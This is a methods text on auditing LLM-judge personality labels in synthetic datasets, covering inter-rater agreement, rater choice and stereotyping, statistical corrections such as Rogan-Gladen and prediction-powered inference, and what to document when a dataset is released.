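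This is the strongest of the four audits, because it covers the whole Big Five, includes middling texts and uses blind ratings. But a correlation depends on the range of texts as well as the judge. Suppose the judge's ratings differ from people's by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the five-point scale. If people's ratings of the texts have a standard deviation of 1.2, the correlation will be 1.2 / √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 0.92. With the same error, if the texts come from a single steering strength and people's ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.4, the correlation will be 0.4 / √(0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.62.

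The individual results loosely fit this explanation. In the paper's main experiment, which used different questions, the average score for outgoing behavior rose from 23 to 98 out of 100 as steering increased, while the score for dependability stayed around 93 at three of the four strengths. The correlations with human ratings were 0.94 for outgoing and 0.88 for dependable. But with only 20 answers per pole, a correlation of 0.91 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.96, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

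Comparing the judge with the average of three experts also raises the correlation, because some of the experts' errors cancel out. Averaging is a sensible way to create a reference label, but readers then need to know how well the experts agreed with each other, which the paper doesn't report. The average ratings were almost identical, at 3.28 for the judge and 3.29 for the experts. This rules out a general tendency for the judge to overrate, although it could still rate some answers too high and others too low.

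The researchers could use the data to calculate the false acceptance rate, which is the measure that matters for filtering. This is the share of answers rated 3 or lower by the experts that the judge rated 4 or 5. The result would still apply only to steered answers, not to texts written from a prompt.

### Agreement among the raters comes first

A judge's correlation with human raters is hard to interpret without knowing how well the raters agree with each other. In Malik and ElSherief's audit, two raters and the judge scored 30 responses for each of four personas, on a scale from 0 to 1 with a description at every quarter point. The judge's scores correlated with the raters' at about 0.79 and 0.78, while the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.95, so the raters saw something consistent in the texts that the judge partly missed. Without the correlation between raters, the judge's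 lower correlations could have meant that the personas were hard to recognize.

For refusals, the raters correlated with each other at 0.96 but with the judge at only 0.77 to 0.78. The judge's correlations with the raters were lowest for "frustrated", the persona closest to a Big Five trait, at 0.65 and 0.70, while the raters correlated with each other at 0.86. Much of the judge's high average therefore comes from the personas that were easiest to identify, such as answering in Chinese (0.96 and 0.99).

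Correlation also did not reveal a constant error. For the Indian culture persona, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.91, but the judge's scores differed from the raters' by 0.20 on average, almost all of it in one direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is nearly the distance between one described level and the next. A fixed threshold applied to these scores would have misclassified many texts near it. The paper also reports that the judge was within 1 point of the raters 100% of the time, which is guaranteed on a scale from 0 to 1.

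For labels in categories, Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would predict. Krippendorff's alpha also works with any number of raters, graded scales and samples with missing ratings. Its values are interpreted like those of kappa, and both are negative if raters agree less than chance would predict.

If agreement is low, the researcher should first read the texts on which the raters disagreed. Unclear instructions are easy to fix by writing a new question and drawing a new sample. If the instructions were clear, the texts may be ambiguous.

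### Correct labels, realistic texts and good texts

An audit may also measure the wrong quality. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) describes *SynthPAI*, a dataset for studying what strangers can infer about people from their online comments. GPT-4 wrote its 7,823 Reddit-style comments as 300 invented people, each with a set age, occupation, income and five other attributes. In a human study, people barely did better than guessing when asked whether a comment was real or generated.

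This is good evidence of realism, which many personality datasets lack, but it doesn't show whether the labels are correct. A comment can sound human without giving any hint of its writer's income. Text that wildly exaggerates extraversion can also be labeled correctly even though it doesn't read like a real message.

Yukhymenko and colleagues checked the labels separately. GPT-4 had generated 4,748 labels for attributes that a reader could infer from the comments. The researchers reviewed every comment by hand, removing poor labels and adding some of their own, which left 4,730. They then combined the labels for each invented person and kept the 1,110 that matched the attributes originally assigned.

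The reviewers checked every comment, which takes far more work than rating a sample, but they could see GPT-4's labels. Like a judge that knows the target, they may have looked for evidence that supported those labels, so their review is weaker evidence than blind ratings. This matters less for facts like age or birthplace, which a specific detail in a comment often reveals, than it would for a trait like conscientiousness.

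The researchers also recorded how hard each attribute was to infer, on a scale of 1 to 5. A personality audit could copy this by asking raters how sure they are. The texts that raters label correctly but with some hesitation would form a difficult test set for judges.

General quality is a third question. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, created 2,000 dialogues in which a simulated user asks a chatbot for career or investment advice. Each user had a demographic profile from a real survey respondent, and the dialogue was supposed to reveal it naturally. GPT-4.1 rated all the dialogues on five criteria. People recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, rated 50 random dialogues per topic, with four people for each batch of 25. The average ratings, out of 5, were:

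| Criterion | Career: judge | Career: people | Investment: judge | Investment: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (fits the profile) | 4.99 | 4.44 | 4.98 | 3.52 |
| Covers the profile | 4.99 | 4.50 | 4.98 | 3.79 |
| Varied | 4.19 | 3.04 | 4.31 | 3.48 |
| On topic | 5.00 | 4.12 | 5.00 | 3.84 |
| Natural | 4.05 | 4.50 | 3.91 | 3.47 |

The judge's overall average was 4.64 for both topics, but an overall average is of little use for checking labels because it combines correctness, the criterion closest to a label check, with variety and naturalness. On correctness alone, the judge found almost no errors in either set, while people scored the investment dialogues nearly a full point lower than the career dialogues. People also rated the career dialogues as more natural than the judge did, so the judge wasn't uniformly more generous.

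Random sampling makes this audit more representative than one that uses extreme pairs. But the raters hardly agreed about individual dialogues. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.15 to 0.22, and for correctness it was −0.07 for career advice and −0.15 for investment advice. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the ratings support the overall quality of the dialogues but can't reliably separate good dialogues from bad ones. Even the averages may partly reflect how generous each batch of raters was.

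Low agreement can have two causes. The dialogues may all fit their profiles about equally well, which leaves little real difference for raters to agree on (a wide range of steering strengths has the opposite effect). Or the raters may have skimmed or had different ideas of "correct", in which case the ratings are mostly noise. A researcher can tell these causes apart by adding a few dialogues with the wrong profile attached, which attentive raters will score low. In a blind personality audit, the researcher can instead add some texts with an unmistakable trait and some with no sign of it, provided these are left out of the results.

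### Choosing the raters

The choice of raters depends on what the label is supposed to mean. If "high extraversion" means that ordinary readers will find the writer outgoing, the raters should be ordinary readers, ideally from varied backgrounds. If it refers to a psychological definition with specific facets, experts are better at noticing when a text shows cheerfulness instead. The experts in *PERSONA* had doctorates in AI or sociology and knew personality psychology, while graduate students and psychologists rated the texts from *Big5-Chat* and *PsychAdapter*.

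Experts who have worked with personality questionnaires may accept a label because they recognize a phrase from one, even when other readers wouldn't see the trait. Experts are also harder to recruit, which tends to keep samples small. A reasonable compromise is to have crowdworkers rate the whole sample and experts rate a random part of it. If the two groups disagree, the dataset's documentation should specify which group's interpretation the labels follow.

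Raters need to know the language well enough for the subtlest texts in the sample. Zhong and colleagues screened their raters for native-level English. Izawa and colleagues' raters were not native speakers, yet 29 times out of 30 they chose the text that the judge had rated as more humorous. The texts in each pair differed so much in humor that this result doesn't show the raters would notice a dry joke in an otherwise serious message.

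If the texts portray particular groups, some raters should belong to those groups. A reader who grew up with a dialect may hear ordinary friendliness where others hear rudeness, and can tell whether a character like the farmer's widow in Neuman and Cohen talks like a real person. Raters should answer separate questions about the trait and the portrayal, since a text can show the trait clearly and still caricature the group. Each group needs several raters, because one person can't speak for everyone in it.

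### Raters hold stereotypes too

Blind raters don't know the assigned label, but they may share the model's associations between writing style and traits. If they all rate a loud message as extraverted, their ratings correctly describe the impression it makes, but the people who write such messages may not be extraverted. Adding raters who share the association won't help, and the association may even increase agreement among them.

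Zhong and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in social psychology, describe stereotyping as applying a group's typical features to a person regardless of the evidence about that person. Stereotyping can be unintentional. A rater who reads that the writer is an accountant may see conscientiousness in a text that shows none.

Replacing people with models wouldn't solve this. In the main experiment of the same study, seven models answered survey questions on behalf of real respondents, using only a demographic profile. In 55 to 83% of cases, five of the models gave answers closer to the group's typical answers than the respondent's own answers were. The comparable figure for people was about 50%.

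Swapping one detail in a text, such as the gender of the writer's partner, can reveal whether raters, as well as judges, associate that detail with a trait. Each rater should see only one version of a text, or the purpose will be obvious. If raters call the writer agreeable in 70% of the texts with one detail and 50% of the texts with the other, the detail is influencing the label. With 40 texts in each version, though, a gap of this size could still be chance, so the test needs a larger sample or several ratings per text. If a text makes sense without the detail, deleting the detail removes the cue for the raters, the judge and any classifier trained on the text.

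## Correcting estimates and documenting the dataset

An audit will usually find some wrong labels. The researcher can then change labels, drop the texts for a trait or pole, or leave the dataset unchanged and correct the figures computed from it. The right choice depends on whether users need each label to be right or only a reliable proportion or average.

### Relabeling and dropping texts

The audited texts are the easiest to fix because the researcher can replace their assigned labels with observer labels, but this barely improves a large dataset. If raters read a random 300 of 10,000 texts and reject 60 labels, about 1,940 of the unread texts probably still have wrong labels. The audited texts are more useful as a small, separate test set with human labels.

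Sometimes the errors have a pattern that justifies renaming a label throughout the dataset. If raters find most of the "low agreeableness" texts contemptuous, "contempt" is the more accurate label, although the researcher still has no good texts for low agreeableness.

If a pole falls short of an accuracy threshold set before the audit, it is better to drop it or write new texts. Suppose a researcher requires 80% correct labels and raters confirm 31 of 50 for low conscientiousness. The 95% interval is 48% to 74%, entirely below the threshold, so the pole fails. Dropping only that pole would leave a classifier with no low texts to compare with the high ones, so the whole trait has to be dropped unless new low-pole texts pass their own audit.

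### Correcting a proportion

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of a chatbot's 10,000 messages sound extraverted, and a judge labels 62% of them extraverted. Correcting this figure requires two rates from an audit. Sensitivity is the share of the messages human raters found extraverted that the judge also labels extraverted. Specificity is the share of the other messages that the judge labels not extraverted, which equals 1 minus the false acceptance rate.

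Let *θ* be the true share and *p* the share the judge reports. The judge's "extraverted" pile contains the messages it recognized and those it wrongly added:

*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the corrected share is (0.62 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.60, or 53.3%. At that share, 533 of 1,000 messages are extraverted. The judge would correctly label about 480 of them and mislabel about 140 of the other 467 as extraverted, for a total of 620, which matches the 62% it reported.

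Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the two rates. If the rates come from 200 randomly chosen messages, the interval in this example is about 44% to 62%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 61% to 63% and miss the true share.

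Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge with these same rates, the raw figure is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above. The correction becomes less stable as the judge gets worse. If sensitivity and specificity add up to only 1.1, the formula divides by 0.1, which multiplies any error in *p* by ten.

The formula extends to graded labels, but it needs an error rate for each way one level can be mistaken for another, which makes 20 rates for a five-level scale. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge biased toward the middle of a six-grade scale. It put 312 items in a grade that should have had 250. The correction reduced the count to about 265 but raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8.

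### Correcting an average

Graded scores are easier to correct if the researcher only wants their average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this. The judge scores all the texts, and people score a random sample of them. The researcher then subtracts the judge's score from the human score for each text in the sample, and adds the average difference to the judge's overall average.

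Suppose a judge rates 10,000 texts for extraversion from 0 to 100, and its scores average 64. On 200 audited texts, human scores average 9 points lower than the judge's. The corrected average is 64 − 9 = 55.

To calculate the interval, assume that human and judge scores both have a standard deviation of 25 and the differences have one of 18. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(18²/200 + 25²/10,000) = 2.5 points.

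The 200 human ratings alone would give a margin of error of 1.96 × 25/√200 = 3.5 points. Reaching 2.5 points without the judge would take about 370 human ratings, so using the judge saves about 170.

The interval is narrower because the differences vary less than the human scores do. A poor judge can widen it. If human and judge scores have the same standard deviation and correlate below 0.5, the differences vary more than the human scores, and the researcher would do better to ignore the judge. A later version, PPI++, reduces this risk by giving a less informative judge less weight. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that with a very poor judge, the PPI++ estimate is close to the average human rating.

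Prediction-powered inference makes no assumptions about how the judge works or how biased it is. However, its basic form requires the audited texts and the rest to be random samples from the same source. The judge must also be independent of the audit, so a researcher who adjusts the judge's prompt until it matches the 200 human ratings needs human ratings of a new sample.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on problems whose answers they knew. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. In every application, the interval that treated the predictions as true missed the right answer. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) also found that the method's intervals were valid, while those from an earlier correction method were valid only under very strong assumptions.

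### Which correction to use

Prediction-powered inference also works for a proportion, if "extraverted" counts as 1 and everything else as 0. These are the approximate margins of error for the chatbot's messages, with the same 200 human ratings in each case:

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 53% | ±7 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 53% | ±9 points |
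| Prediction-powered inference | 53% | ±6 points |

Correcting with sensitivity and specificity is less precise here than using human ratings alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens, assuming an unlimited number of judged texts. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to help. Just above that level, it helps only when the true share is near one half, and at 90% it helps for true shares from about 17% to 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another test set, AlpacaEval.

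Correcting with sensitivity and specificity works even when the audit contains a different share of extraverted texts than the texts being measured. Suppose the same judge reads a second batch in which 20% of the messages are extraverted. It will label 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 42% of them extraverted. The formula gives (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 20%, the true share. Subtracting the 8.7 points by which the judge was too high in the first batch would instead give 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a variant for this situation that also uses the judge's error rates.

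Prediction-powered inference is the better default for most audits of a finished dataset, because the researcher can sample the texts at random. The other correction suits a judge whose error rates stay the same across batches, which is a strong assumption.

### Comparing groups of texts

A single overall correction isn't enough for comparing groups. Suppose half of the messages from both younger and older writers are extraverted, and a judge labels about 90% of each group's messages correctly. If the judge treats exclamation marks as a sign of extraversion and younger writers use more of them, all its errors for younger writers could be reserved messages labeled extraverted, and all its errors for older writers could be extraverted messages labeled reserved. It would then label 60% of the younger group's messages extraverted and 40% of the older group's, a 20-point difference even though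 the true rates are equal.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. In one of their simulations, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their method, design-based supervised learning, trains a model to predict the human label from the judge's label and other information about the text. An unaudited text keeps its prediction, while an audited text gets

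prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being audited.

For example, if the prediction is 0.7, the raters answer "no" (0) and the text had a 5% chance of being audited, its value is 0.7 − 0.7/0.05 = −13.3. This value makes no sense for a single text, but the text also represents 19 similar ones that nobody read, and the average over the dataset is correct. The researcher uses these values in place of labels in an ordinary regression, such as one on the writers' age.

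The method works even if the judge is badly biased, as long as every text had a known, nonzero chance of being audited. The stratified audit of kept, middling and rejected texts meets this condition because the researcher chose how many texts to draw from each band. An audit of only the kept texts does not meet it if the estimate is meant to cover everything the generator wrote.

Egami and colleagues also tried the method on existing datasets. On one about misinformation, a model's labels were 77.6% accurate, and the share of misinformation estimated from them was biased by 9 percentage points. The 95% intervals based on those labels contained the true share in only 0.6% of trials, compared with 96.2% with the correction and 100 human labels.

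The corrected values are only meaningful in aggregate, so they can't replace the labels in a released dataset. The method also assumes the human labels are right, and it can't cover texts that weren't available when the raters did their work.

Researchers may also want to use synthetic texts to learn more about people from a small human dataset. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) combines real data with proxy and synthetic data through the generalized method of moments, which defines the quantity of interest through equations that hold on average at its true value. For an average score, the equation is that the differences between the scores and the true average have a mean of zero. The equations that define the quantity refer to the real data, so synthetic texts can make an estimate about people more precise but can't change which quantity is estimated.

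### Can a judge replace a rater?

The corrections above all keep people in the process. To find out whether a judge could take the place of one human rater, a researcher can leave out each rater in turn and check whether that rater or the judge agrees more with the others. Suppose three people rate 100 texts:

| Rater left out | Rater's agreement with the other two | Judge's agreement with the same two |
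|---|---|---|
| Ana | 71% | 76% |
| Ben | 78% | 74% |
| Chloe | 77% | 75% |

The judge does better than Ana and slightly worse than Ben and Chloe. With 100 texts, differences this small could be due to chance, so the judge seems about as good as a typical rater in this group. Because the judge is much cheaper than a person, the researcher should decide beforehand how much worse it may be.

This test is too easy to pass if the raters hardly agree with each other. When their answers are close to random, a judge that guesses can do as well as any of them.

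A judge that passes the test can still make harmful errors. Other raters can outvote Ana when she misreads a text, but a judge that labels 10,000 texts by itself will repeat its mistakes throughout the dataset. Geng and colleagues' judge did about as well as a person, yet it accepted many doubtful labels. Using a judge that passes can reduce the number of ratings each text needs, but figures based on its labels must still be corrected using an audit.

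### Error rates from one set of texts may not fit another

A judge's error rates may be quite different on human writing or another model's output than on synthetic texts, so applying a correction from one kind of text to another can make estimates worse. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.70 on synthetic texts, but 0.70 and 0.80 on human texts, where the trait is harder to see. If half of the human texts are extraverted, the judge will label 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 45% of them extraverted. Correcting this with the rates from the synthetic texts gives (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 25%, much further from the truth than the raw figure. Correcting it with the rates from the human texts gives 50%.

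Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's errors depend only on the true label, and they acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could break this assumption. Fiedler shows how much harm that can do. Two judges marked answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

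| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, with separate human labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the mistake much worse, and the intervals put the wrong model clearly ahead. The judges were far better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. With Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (which is zero for a judge that guesses) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, so even separate audits don't fully correct for a judge this poor.

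A shared correction can misestimate the gap between two models even when the judges' error rates are similar for both. In mathematics, the judges' quality did not clearly differ between the two models, whose true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Qwen 6 to 9 points ahead.

This evidence comes from exam questions, but trait judges are probably at least as vulnerable, since they respond to style and a generator's texts often show a trait more plainly than people's writing does. The audit sample must therefore come from the texts being measured. To compare how extraverted two chatbots sound, a researcher needs people to rate a sample from each. The published result should include the raw and corrected figures, the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each chatbot, and intervals that account for uncertainty in both the audit and the judged texts. If a judge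 does poorly on one of the chatbots, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of picking the correction with the most favorable result.

### What to publish with the dataset

Later users can make these corrections only if they know where the labels came from and what the audit covered. The table lists what they need, with the details that Floroiu gives in the paper on *Big5PersonalityEssays*:

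| Item | What to publish | *Big5PersonalityEssays* |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Exact version, dates and settings | GPT-4-turbo; no exact version, dates or settings |
| Prompts | Full wording, human examples, and the level requested for each text | A description of the prompts, but not their wording or a list of the student essays used |
| Released label | Its source and the meaning of "high" | 1 for above average and 0 for below; source unclear |
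| Judge | Exact version, prompt and threshold | None reported |
| Rejected texts | The texts, their scores and the reasons | None mentioned; the paper gives both 400 and 399 as the number of essays |
| Audit | Sampling, question, raters, agreement, and results for each pole | None reported |
| Permitted uses | Suitable and unsuitable uses, and the evidence for them | Research, chatbots, teaching and recruitment; no uses ruled out |

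The dataset's GitHub repository may fill some of these gaps. The most important gap is that the paper doesn't specify whether the released labels are the ones Floroiu requested or the ones GPT-4-turbo returned with each essay. Publishing both in separate columns would make this clear.

The uses also go well beyond the evidence. Floroiu suggests that the dataset could make clinical diagnoses more precise and help employers match candidates to jobs, and calls it "scientifically validated". The only support he offers is statistics on the labels themselves. A more cautious entry for permitted uses could read:

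> This dataset is suitable for practicing text classification and for studying how GPT-4-turbo portrays personality. No human raters have checked the labels, so it is not suitable for assessing people or choosing between judges.

An audit of this dataset would be fairly small. Every essay is labeled for all five traits, so a random sample of 100 essays would provide 100 labels per trait, or about 50 per pole. Three raters per label would bring the total to 1,500 ratings. Different people should rate different traits, because someone who has just decided that a writer is anxious may also see the writer as less sociable.
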